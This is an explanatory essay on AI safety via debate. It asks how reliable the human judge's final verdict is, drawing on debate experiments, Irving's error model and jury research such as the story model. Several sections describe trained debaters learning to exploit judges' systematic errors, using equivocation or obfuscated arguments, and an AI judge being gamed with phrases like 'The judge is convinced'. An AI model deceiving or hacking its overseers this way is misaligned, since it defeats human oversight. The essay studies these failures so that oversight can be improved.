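# How reliable is the human verdict at the end of an AI debate? The evidence from cognitive science

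## How an AI debate ends in a human decision

AI safety via debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person, the judge, reads the argument and picks the answer that seems right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* to address a problem that researchers call scalable oversight. Developers teach AI systems what people want largely by asking people to rate what the systems produce, which stops working when a system produces a proof or a large program that the raters cannot check. A rival system with an incentive to find the mistake might help, because a wrong step is often easier to recognise once someone points it out.

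However capable the two debaters are, an AI debate ends with a human decision. People's judgements enter AI training at every stage, and Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues complain in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the cognitive and social properties of these judgements "remain strikingly under-examined". Debate relies heavily on one such judgement, the human's final verdict.

### One debate from start to finish

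Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people online to judge debates about technical subjects that few of them would know well. One subject was supersonic aircraft, and one question within it concerned US policy in the 1970s. Did the government restrict a market for such aircraft that already existed, or did it confine itself to exploratory research? (The first answer is the right one.)

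The judge first chose between the two answers without any help and rated their own confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers had assigned each answer to a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, with instructions to defend it. Each copy wrote three turns of at most 100 words. The two wrote simultaneously, so each saw only what the other had written in earlier rounds. After reading the finished transcript, which was about 600 words at most, the judge gave a verdict by choosing between the answers again, and gave a new confidence rating.

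Experimenters assign answers to the debaters so that they know exactly one side is right. In the game Irving and colleagues described, each AI states its own answer, which may be the same as the other's, and the debaters take turns. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and the judge alone decides who wins. Their sample instruction was that the winner is the agent "who said the most useful true thing". In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about debates his group ran at New York University, Bowman (2023) asks judges to apply a stricter standard. Even if they find one debater clearer and more responsive, they should answer 50–50 if that debater has not fully made the case. Two judges with the same impression of a debate could therefore return different verdicts because their instructions differ.

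How the verdict is used depends on the purpose of the debate. Someone who wants an answer can act on it, while a developer can use it as a training signal. In Bowman's version, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A earns A's debater a small reward and B's debater a small penalty, and over many debates both systems shift towards whatever wins. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also proposed training another model to predict people's verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. After training, the AI can give its opening answer without a debate, because it has learned to choose answers that would survive an opponent's attack.

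Acting on one mistaken verdict leads to one wrong answer, but if judges make the same mistake predictably during training, the debaters can learn to provoke it. Researchers call this judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's weaknesses instead of by being right. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that training would favor honesty instead.

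### What the judge does not know

Irving and Askell (2019) say in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that a debate experiment is worthwhile only if the debaters know more than the judge, because otherwise asking the judge directly is enough. Experimenters therefore have to create an information gap between debaters and judge, and they have done so in quite different ways.

Bowman's group used multiple-choice questions about stories that take 20 to 45 minutes to read. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. This advantage disappears if the debate runs long enough for them to quote the entire story. Carro and colleagues hid no text, but their debaters were a strong model and their judges were people without expertise. These judges had to weigh two fluent accounts of a field they had never studied, which is a different task from using a quotation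 to catch a false claim. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the favourable findings on debate come from experiments that withhold reference material from the judge, which creates an artificial barrier.

The gap between the debaters' knowledge and the judge's cannot be total either. Irving and Askell give the example of a coin flip that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. The judge has nothing to check, so no amount of argument will help.

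Accurate verdicts after a debate don't by themselves show that the opposition between the debaters helped, because any well-informed AI might have helped the judge as much. Experimenters usually test this by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI, the consultant, argues for one assigned answer and the judge can question it before deciding. The consultant is assigned the wrong answer in some sessions and the right one in others, so a judge who believes everything gains nothing. The difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy estimates how much the opponent contributes. Carro and colleagues treat consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training from human feedback, where a person rates the output of one system that has learned to produce what raters like. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a third condition, in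 which the judge sees only the answer without any argument, to check whether both debate and consultancy make judges worse.

### One verdict, or a dispute that narrows

Everything above describes a single verdict on a whole transcript. In another design, recursive debate, the debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until the person has one small question to answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. In a small version, suppose Alice says that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to give a count for each half of the range, and says four in 0–7 and three in 8–15. Bob, her opponent, says the count for the upper half is false. Alice splits that half into one prime in 8–11 and two in 12–15, and Bob disputes 12–15. She then says there is one in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and Bob disputes 14–15. Alice says that 14 is not prime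 and 15 is. The judge checks 15, sees that it is three times five, and rules against Alice. The judge has only had to add a few small numbers and test one. Each round halves the range, so a billion numbers would need only about 30 rounds.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described debate in general terms. One debater has a tree of supporting claims in mind, and the other searches it for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent picks the most suspicious leaf and it turns out to be sound, that is evidence for the whole tree.

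In theory, debate can require far less human effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's values for that step and its two inputs. For a computation of *s* steps, the judge reads log₂(*s*) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

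Debates about primes and circuits are easy cases, because anyone can verify the answer to the last question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works through a messier one. Alice, an AI doing social science, claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If she is wrong about the assumption, at most half do, so she has mislabelled at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob draws one paper at random from the two-thirds on her list, and the chance that it is mislabelled is at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. (Had she claimed 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the result, and the rules let Bob win by pointing that out.) The debate then moves to the paper Bob drew, and may split into narrower questions.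 After *d* rounds like this one, the chance that he has picked a false claim every time is at least (1/4)^*d*, or 1 in 64 for three rounds, so the procedure has to run many times.

Recursion narrows the question, but a person still has to decide something at the end of every run. Here it might be whether one published paper is sound, which still takes judgment. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement accompanying the original paper, conceded that people might be poor judges of even the simplest disputed facts.

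### Holistic is one thing, unexplained is another

Describing the verdict on a transcript as a gut feeling conflates two properties. A judgement is holistic if the person reaches it from an overall impression of the evidence, without scoring the parts and combining the scores by a rule. It is unexplained if the person cannot reliably report what caused it.

Either can occur without the other. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about where to go on holiday, in which one AI recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. Suppose the judge chooses Bali because that side's story is coherent, without scoring any of the arguments, and says that the passport reply changed their view of the whole debate. Researchers then show similar judges the transcript without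 that reply, and the preference for Bali disappears. The judge's explanation was therefore right, even though the verdict was holistic.

Suppose a judge marks each of ten papers sound or unsound and accepts the claim if at least six are sound. Anyone can check the count, so the way the marks are combined is not holistic. But the judge may mark the fourth paper unsound because something about it seems off, without being able to say what, or may blame a small sample when the real cause was the clumsy English. This judgement is unexplained even though it is not holistic. Recursive debate has the same weakness. Narrowing the dispute leaves a person fewer parts to weigh together, but it does not ensure that they can correctly explain their answer to the small question that remains.

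The idea of an unexplained last step has two sources, which support it less than they may seem to. One is mathematical theory, in which the judge is represented as an oracle, a device that answers questions and whose inner workings nobody examines. Li and colleagues write that all earlier theoretical work on debate has represented the judge this way. The oracle gives no reasons because theorists chose to leave them out of the model, which is compatible with judges who can explain their decisions well.

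Irving and Askell, the other source, start from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules, and that people may be unable to report the reasoning behind their intuitions about values. If so, they suggest, people might still judge particular cases well, and an AI could learn from those judgements. This premise is conditional and concerns values, so it doesn't imply that nobody can explain a verdict on whether a 1970s aircraft market existed. Irving and Askell also favour debate partly because it might reveal people's reasoning as well as their snap preferences.

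### What "reliable" would mean

The correctness of verdicts is measured separately from judges' ability to explain them. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known right answer. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. Equal gains in accuracy do not represent equal gains in ability, because going from 84% to 92% is much harder than going from 50% to 58%.

Signal detection theory deals with this. It is a set of methods from psychology for measuring how well people tell two things apart, and the essay *Can we trust the judge* proposes applying it to debate. Imagine that each answer leaves the judge with an impression of strength, which varies randomly from debate to debate. The right answer's impression is stronger on average, by an amount called d′ (say "d-prime"), measured in standard deviations of that random variation. The judge picks whichever answer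 feels stronger. The difference between two independent impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so a judge with no leaning towards either position on the page is right whenever a normally distributed quantity with mean d′ and standard deviation √2 comes out above zero. Solving for d′ gives

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The judges in Bowman's study reached about 84% in its later stages; z(0.84) is 0.99, so d′ is about 1.4. Carro and colleagues' judges got 57.6% right after a debate, where z is 0.19 and d′ about 0.27. (The two groups had different questions and very different amounts of practice, so the comparison says little about debate as such.)

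The simple formula understates how well a judge can tell the answers apart if the judge leans towards one position. Suppose a judge is right in 95% of debates when the correct answer comes first and in 60% when it comes second. Average accuracy is 77.5%, for which the simple formula gives 1.07. Calculating from the two rates separately, as (z(0.95) + z(0.60)) ÷ √2, gives 1.34. The judge loses some accuracy by favouring whichever answer comes first. Carro and colleagues presented every debate in both orders for this sort of reason.

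Agreement between judges is easier to measure than accuracy, because nobody needs to know the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence. Two judges who err independently agree on about 73% of debates (0.84² + 0.16²) whether each is right 84% of the time or 16% of the time. Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In an informal trial that Irving and Askell describe, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson who had been present throughout picked the liar because of a misunderstanding about what the question was. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. If ten readers of that transcript shared it, they would all agree on the wrong answer.

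A judge is well calibrated if about 75% of the verdicts given with 75% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. *Empirical Progress on Debate* treats calibration as a goal in its own right, since a calibrated judge can avoid serious mistakes by holding back when unsure. Calibration doesn't replace accuracy, because a judge who guesses between two answers and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless. Measuring calibration also depends on what the confidence scale means. On Carro and colleagues' scale, 0 meant "not at all confident", but the probability that a judge's preferred answer out of two is right should never fall below 50%. Such ratings can show whether confident verdicts are right more often, but they can't be read directly as percentages.

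All of these measures rely on a distinction between random and systematic errors. Random errors vary between judges or from day to day and average out over many verdicts, whereas systematic errors are shared or predictable and do not average out. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists likely causes of systematic errors, including prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* explains that asking more often is enough to overcome random errors, but if people are consistently wrong about a question, the procedure has to find a different question to ask them.

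According to the same post, systematic error is hard to measure in advance. Suppose that people are wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet. Trained debaters will instead bring them the questions they have learned in training to steer towards, and if most of those fall within that 1%, the judge could be wrong most of the time.

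## Three views of how far the decision can be trusted

Researchers who know debate well disagree about how much to trust the final verdict. Some think an honest debater will usually beat a liar in front of a careful judge. Others expect trained debaters to learn where judges make mistakes and win by exploiting them. A more recent proposal assumes the judge will make mistakes and changes the rules of debate to limit their effect. These aren't rival camps, since Geoffrey Irving was first author of the founding paper, co-wrote a paper on the ways human supervision fails, and wrote the proposal for coping with a fallible judge.

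### An honest debater should win

The case for trusting the verdict begins with Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A lie has to fit many facts. When the opponent raises one that it doesn't fit, the liar must either concede or invent a second lie, which must also fit the facts. The honest debater doesn't have this problem and can keep pressing until the disagreement concerns something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

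In an informal test with people, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each player could reveal a single pixel. If the picture shows a cat, the honest player might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar, who is defending a dog, can't admit this and says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. The dispute narrows until the liar has nothing plausible to say about one pixel, and the honest player reveals it. The honest side usually won. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell warn against making much of this, because a judge can catch a human liar by demanding as many details as possible in 15 seconds, while a machine might lie fluently at that speed.

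If the central claim is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Honesty would then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither debater could gain by changing strategy alone. Training would still have to find that strategy and stay near it. Irving and colleagues worry that two debaters who have become honest might forget how to expose lies, and that one could then go back to lying and win for a while. However, the game does not reward falsehood in itself, since both debaters may give the same answer.

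Why should someone who can't answer a question be able to judge a debate about it? Irving and colleagues offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Replace the judge with a fast algorithm *H* that accepts or rejects a statement. ("Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.) Working alone on a question *q*, *H* can solve only the problems that fast algorithms can solve, a class called P. If one AI proposes an answer *x* and *H* checks it, together they can handle the larger class NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Add an opponent who may reply with any *y*, and the proposer wins when

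∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

that is, when there is an *x* that *H* accepts whatever *y* the opponent replies. Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of moves can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Finding the best move in a game of Go with a turn limit is one of them. A novice has no idea what the best move is, but can count the score once two strong players have finished the game.

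The theorem supports human verdicts less than it may seem to. It shows that a suitable *H* exists for each problem, and this *H* makes no mistakes. But nobody can redesign a human judge to suit the question, and Irving and colleagues call the result only an analogy.

Still, the judge may need surprisingly little knowledge. They imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference. The free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, and left adjoints are unique, so the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can see that the conclusion follows. They expect this example to make readers uneasy, and it should, because a debater might slip in a step that only looks logical.

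Their one formal experiment used machines as both debaters and judge. A neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels got 59.4% right. In the debate version, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels the network saw, and the liar had to commit beforehand to one wrong digit. The honest player won on 88.9% of images. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the network chose among ten digits on its own but only two after a debate, while the liar got credit for the best of nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to commit, the honest player's share fell to 74.4%, so the result depended heavily on the rules as well as the judge.

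The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber give a psychological reason for optimism. According to their argumentative theory of reasoning, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with one another. The theory says people are lazy and one-sided when producing their own arguments, but more demanding when somebody else is trying to convince them. If they are right, debate suits human judges, because the machines produce the arguments and people only have to evaluate them, which they do comparatively well. However, the theory is about people arguing with people, and an AI that has practised on thousands of verdicts is a different sort of opponent.

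Irving and colleagues themselves warn that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. This could be especially troublesome in a debate, which follows a single line of argument. If the judge rejects a premise that both debaters accept, an honest reply built on that premise fails.

Irving and Askell therefore describe debate as an amplifier of whatever the judge brings to it. They discuss a well-known experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the name sounded White or African American. In a debate about whether to interview one of these applicants, a debater can point out that the objection to the applicant rests on the name, which improves the verdict if the judge is biased but willing to correct it. If the judge welcomes anything that confirms the bias, a debater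 can supply respectable-sounding reasons for it, and the verdict gets worse than it would have been without the debate. They suggest that there may be a threshold of ability above which debate makes judges better and below which it makes them worse. They call this an intuition and don't know which side of the threshold people fall on.

A small calculation shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose a claim is true, and Alice, who defends it, can choose between two supporting arguments. Bob has two objections to each. All four objections are bad, but the judge sees through each one only with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the debaters know which would succeed. Alice wins if at least one of her arguments faces no successful objection, which has probability

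1 − (1 − *p*²)².

For *p* = 0.7 this is 0.74, and for *p* = 0.55 it is 0.51. If each objection opens a further dispute of the same shape, the result of one calculation becomes the *p* of the next. After four layers, a judge who answers 70% of the small questions correctly gives the right verdict in 94% of debates, while one who answers 55% correctly does so in only 26%, even though 55% is better than guessing. Adding layers makes the verdict more reliable only if the judge answers more than about 62% of the small questions correctly. This threshold also depends on the shape of the dispute. If Alice's claim is false and Bob is honest, he benefits from choosing last, and the threshold drops to about 38%. Irving and Askell warned that the threshold might differ widely between questions.

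A weak judge can still be useful. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026; RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues deliberately weakened an AI judge of mathematics. With one extra turn for rebuttal, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did without the extra turn.

### Trained debaters will find the weak spot

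The digit experiment gave an early hint of trouble, because the liars (in fact a search algorithm) found where the combination of rules and judge was easiest to exploit. When the network saw random pixels, its mistakes fell on many different digits. When the liars chose the pixels, their successes clustered on eights and nines, and it was particularly easy to pass off a five as an eight or a four as a nine. Players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest player could not show a gap where an eight would have a stroke.

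To expect the same with human judges, one has to believe that people's errors are predictable and that debaters can learn to provoke them. There is plenty of support for predictability. Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased judgement that changes with context
- values that are plural and contested
- limited attention and throughput
- limited ability to think through what would have happened otherwise
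- limited expertise for checking answers

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point to decades of research on how people compare options, which has found, for example, that adding an irrelevant alternative can change which of two options people prefer. A debater might exploit this without saying anything false, by mentioning a third answer that resembles its own but is plainly worse.

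Debaters learn whatever wins verdicts, because training rewards it. The opponent has an incentive to expose a trick, but has to persuade the same judge. If the judge's prejudice is strong enough to survive an honest rebuttal, the opponent's best move is to exploit another prejudice.

The debater that emerges may lie only occasionally. Suppose the truth beats every available lie on 90 questions out of 100, and the judge's bias makes a false answer win on the other 10. The most successful debater tells the truth 90 times and lies 10 times. Someone who tested it on a few ordinary questions might well see only honest answers, but would be wrong to conclude that its strategy was to be honest.

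Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply the argument to recursive debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' account of the paper, systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and a safe procedure must work in the worst case, across all the claims that debaters can steer towards, not just on average. Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that a diverse jury might reduce the danger, though not if its members share the same bias. Carro and colleagues concede that their own experiment tests only the average case, because their debaters had to defend fixed answers and could not look for weak spots.

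None of this proves that human judges make errors that debaters can exploit and opponents can't correct. Irving and colleagues expected an opponent to win by pointing out attempted manipulation, and they proposed keeping statements short so that manipulation would take many statements. AI judges, at least, do get fooled. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an AI trained on a judge's approval alone learned to write remarks such as "The judge is convinced", and adding a debate opponent reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

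In 2019 and 2020, Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran debates with people in all the roles, looking for strategies that would break the procedure. The human debaters found ways to win dishonestly. Two of these strategies matter here because they make the procedure fail for different reasons.

One is ambiguous wording. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge is safe because inspectors found no significant cracks. Bob produces a report of a two-millimetre crack. Alice replies that by "significant" she meant dangerous. Several turns later she argues that the bridge needs no repairs this year, which would follow only if there were no cracks at all. Bob objects that she has changed the meaning of her words. The judge may see this as quibbling, and Alice can always produce another definition.

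The remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob may question a copy of Alice saved just after she made the claim about cracks. Bob asks whether a two-millimetre crack would count as significant. If the copy says yes, the inspectors' report refutes the claim, and if it says no, the later step about repairs fails. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate and can't tell which answer will help, so an equivocating debater risks contradicting itself. Nobody can return a human witness to an earlier state of mind, but it is easy to save a copy of an AI system and question it afresh each time.

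Cross-examination doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose a 1,000-digit number is the product of two enormous primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 100 ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. One of these 100 statements must be false, but to find it Bob would have to make substantial progress in factoring the number, which is too hard for him. If he has to challenge one range, he has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the right one, and his chances shrink further as the debate splits that range. Questioning copies of Alice is useless because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

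In this case Bob could show the judge his fast test, if the rules allow it. But experts often know that an argument must be wrong from a feel for the subject that they can't demonstrate briefly. The judge can't reward Bob just for insisting that there is a mistake somewhere, because he could say the same about any long argument, including a sound one.

Barnes's picture of debate, in which the opponent, Bob, tests the most suspicious leaf of the tree, assumes that he can tell which leaf is suspicious. If he can't, Alice wins even if the judge is perfect. The judge might check a single division, correctly find that it leaves a remainder, and award victory to a false claim. Obfuscated arguments therefore show that debate can be unreliable even when the human's decisions are perfectly reliable, which makes them a different problem from judge hacking. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator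 Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras respond by changing Bob's job. Alice still breaks the problem into subclaims, but instead of choosing one to attack, Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to show where an estimate is off. In the example, he could put about 99% on every range, which is reasonable for each and still consistent with the number not being prime.

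### Planning for a judge who errs

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from 2025, assumes that the judge will sometimes be systematically wrong and that nobody will know where. The human oracle is a function

*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*,

which takes a question from the set *X* and returns a probability distribution over the answers in *Y*. It returns a distribution because people are inconsistent. Asked whether a particular paper is sound, *H* might give 80% "yes" and 20% "no". The crucial assumption is that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, when somebody draws the questions from a specified distribution μ.

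Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob, the critic, tries to refute it. Irving also lets Bob override some of the human's answers. Before the debate starts, Bob chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the human's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives any set of human errors up to that size.

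Suppose that ε is 2% and that Bob must overrule the answers to 1.5% of all questions to defeat Alice's main argument. He can do that, so the argument fails, even if it is sound and the people who answered were right. If Alice also has an independent second argument, and defeating it would take a different 1.5%, Bob can't defeat both, because that would take 3%. Alice knows his rule before she begins, so she wins with the argument he has left alone. Every claim therefore needs spare support, and some true claims fail because they have none.

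How far a 2% error rate lets us trust the verdict depends on which questions it was measured on, because trained debaters don't bring the judge ordinary questions. Say people get 200 out of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, and debaters steer half of all debates to end on questions like those 200. Then 500 of every 1,000 debates end on a question that people get wrong, and up to half the verdicts are wrong, although the judge hasn't changed. If debaters make such questions *c* times as common as they ordinarily are, the error rate rises from ε to *c*ε, and in this example *c* is 25.

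If Bob's 2% allowance refers to ordinary questions, it covers the whole troublesome set, and a well-informed Bob can overrule the human in all 500 of those debates. If it refers to the questions on which trained debates end, he can overrule the human in only 20 of the 1,000, and the assumption that people err at most 2% of the time is false. Irving notes that developers can always watch trained debaters to find out which questions they ask. The distribution of ordinary questions may be harder to determine.

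Somebody also has to check that Bob stays within his allowance, and a full list of the questions he wants to overrule would be too long to write out. Irving therefore adapts cross-examination. The developers save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a human question, they ask Cliff whether to reject the answer, then reset him. They can also test him on a random sample of ordinary questions. If the limit is 2%, he should reject about 20 in 1,000, and if he rejects 40 he is cheating. Irving admits that Cliff would need to have worked out much of his reasoning in advance, and he isn't sure how to avoid this. It is also unclear how much of the guarantee holds when the debaters have limited ability, as real ones do.

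In a comment on the post, the researcher Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure ε, since many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Dai also worries about Bob's power to overrule answers. If every question asks whether some computer program will eventually stop, the programs relevant to any one claim are a tiny share of all programs, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer and stay well within his limit. Alice would then lose unless she could prove the claim without the oracle.

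Irving replies that there are roughly two ways to set ε. Where extra effort produces better answers, developers can compare ordinary verdicts with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. This gives some idea of the error rate if they also know μ, which is hard to know. Alternatively, they can raise ε until debate stops being useful for some task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving says this option "isn't amazing", and Dai's objection still seems to me to apply. It finds the largest error rate that developers can guard against while keeping debate useful, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate. The comparison with expert teams is better, but it detects only mistakes that expertise and time would remove, so the measured error rate will be too low if experts share laypeople's blind spots.

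The commenter Roger Dearnaley thinks a single number is too crude. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Some of these conditions produce scattered errors, while others bias everyone in the same direction.

Thorough checking is more realistic when a human has to read as little as the 23 bits in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis. If each debate ends in one small question, five experts could each spend an hour on every final question from 200 debates, for a total of 1,000 hours. No such team could check every step of 200 long computations. But relying on so little human input also leaves little protection against human error, because when one answer settles the whole dispute, an error in it makes the verdict wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count what a judge must read to decide correctly, assuming the judge reads it correctly.

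### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about how people behave, including how they reach a verdict. In the theory of debate, a debater can win by refuting one important step in the opponent's argument. Irving and colleagues doubt that people will naturally judge this way. Suppose Bob makes an emotionally powerful point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading. Under their rules Alice should win, but the judge may still believe the powerful point. If people decide from an overall impression, an honest debater who finds the flaw may lose to an opponent with a more persuasive story.

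Whether judges can report their reasons accurately also matters, though less than one might think. Accurate reports would help developers catch judge hacking early, because a judge could say that the third, irrelevant answer had changed their verdict. Inaccurate reports may reassure developers with reasons that played no part in the decision. Irving's error model doesn't require reports, only that judges' answers are wrong rarely enough. The optimists don't strictly need them either, as long as the better argument wins.

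That condition needs evidence. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts that people will respond to the quality of other people's arguments, while belief bias would lead them to favour conclusions they already hold. Both effects can be real, and their relative size on the questions being debated would determine whether an honest debater can overcome a judge's mistaken prior belief.

Even judges who respond to good arguments might respond just as much to confidence or fluency. Training makes both debaters more persuasive. If the truth gives the honest debater better arguments to use, training should help it more than the liar, and verdicts should improve as debaters do. If debaters learn to hack the judge, verdicts should get worse as debaters improve, at least on some questions. Debaters may find those questions only after long training, so early success wouldn't rule this out.

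Finally, how much additional judges could help depends on whether errors average out. Debaters make this harder to establish because they can turn harmless-looking errors into systematic ones. In the threshold calculation, the judge's mistakes were scattered at random over the objections, and Bob won because he knew which objections they affected.

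## Do people decide a case as a whole or piece by piece?

If judges decide from an overall impression, refuting one essential step may not be enough to win a debate. Psychologists have studied for decades how jurors perform a similar task, listening to two advocates and then choosing between them. Most of the evidence suggests that people judge a case as a whole when they hear everything before deciding. They seem to reason more piece by piece when asked for their opinion after each item.

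### Jurors look for a story

The best-known account of jurors' decisions is the story model. *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (Pennington and Hastie, 1987) divides it into three stages. First, jurors arrange the evidence, which reaches them out of order and with gaps, into a sequence of events connected by causes and intentions. They fill the gaps from what they know about how people behave. They then learn the available verdicts and the requirements for each, usually from the court judge's instructions at the end of the trial. Finally, they look for the verdict that best matches their story. If the defendant in the story was "pinned against a wall", for instance, a juror must decide whether that meets the requirement for self-defence that the defendant was unable to escape. In this model, the original testimony affects the verdict only through the story.

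In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) explain what makes a juror accept one story over another. A good story covers most of the evidence and is coherent, meaning that it doesn't contradict itself, fits what the juror knows about the world, and leaves out no important part such as a motive. A juror who can tell two good stories about the same evidence should be less confident in either.

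Their essay applies the model to the murder trial of the former American football player O.J. Simpson, whom a jury acquitted in 1995. The prosecution told a single story that ran almost minute by minute from Simpson's anger at his ex-wife to his flight to Chicago. The defence offered several partial stories, including one in which police officers planted blood and another in which careless technicians contaminated it. Because the prosecution had committed itself early to a detailed account of the investigation, the defence could point out many small inconsistencies in it. Hastie and Pennington call their analysis speculative, but it suggests that a debater who gives a full and honest account also gives the opponent more details to attack, and that a judge may not see how little some of those details matter.

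Jurors might decide first and make up the story afterwards to justify their verdict, which could explain two findings. In Pennington and Hastie's early interviews, people who chose different verdicts told different stories, although they understood the verdict options in much the same way. In a later memory test, people tended to say they recognised sentences that belonged to the story behind their own verdict, including sentences they had never heard.

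Pennington and Hastie therefore changed how easy it was to build each story. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with 50 statements from the prosecution followed by 50 from the defence, and asked for a verdict of murder or not guilty. Each side's statements came either in the order in which the events had happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had described them at the trial (witness order). The share of students who chose "guilty" varied greatly:

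| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students heard the same 100 statements in every condition. If they had weighed each statement separately and added up the results, the order within each side should have made no difference. Jurors who add up evidence may miss some of it when a jumbled account is harder to follow, but even then the effect of a piece of evidence would depend on how somebody arranges it.

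Another result fits the model less well. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Under the model, two good stories should have made them less sure, and Pennington and Hastie say they hadn't predicted the increase. Two capable AI debaters will both present their material well, which may make judges more confident without making them more accurate.

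### Arguments change to fit the verdict

Many disputes don't have much of a story. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, invented a lawsuit that mixed disputes about events with disputes about law and policy. A software company called Quest sues an investor, Jack Smith, for libel. He had posted a negative message about the company online, and soon afterwards it went bankrupt. The two sides disagree about six things:

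- whether the message was well founded
- whether it caused the bankruptcy
- whether Smith acted out of spite
- whether he broke a company regulation
- whether society should regulate speech on the internet
- whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which can be sued for libel, or a telephone system, which can't

Before they knew anything about the lawsuit, 54 students rated similar claims in unrelated scenarios on a scale from −5 to 5. A few minutes later they read the case, gave a verdict as if they were the court judge, and rated the claims again as arguments in the case. Holyoak and Simon converted the ratings so that positive numbers favoured Quest. (Their main analysis leaves out six students who changed their minds between a preliminary leaning and the final verdict.)

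At the start, the students who would later decide for Quest had an average score of 0.37, and those who would decide for Smith averaged −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56, so the gap grew from about 0.6 points to 3. Opinions on all six disputed issues moved towards the verdict. At first, both groups found it mildly convincing to compare the internet to a newspaper and to a telephone system. Later, Quest's supporters thought it was like a newspaper and unlike a telephone system, while Smith's supporters thought the reverse.

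The students had split almost evenly, 26 to 22, yet three-quarters rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. If the lawsuit had a right answer, about half the students got it wrong, and most of them can't have felt very unsure.

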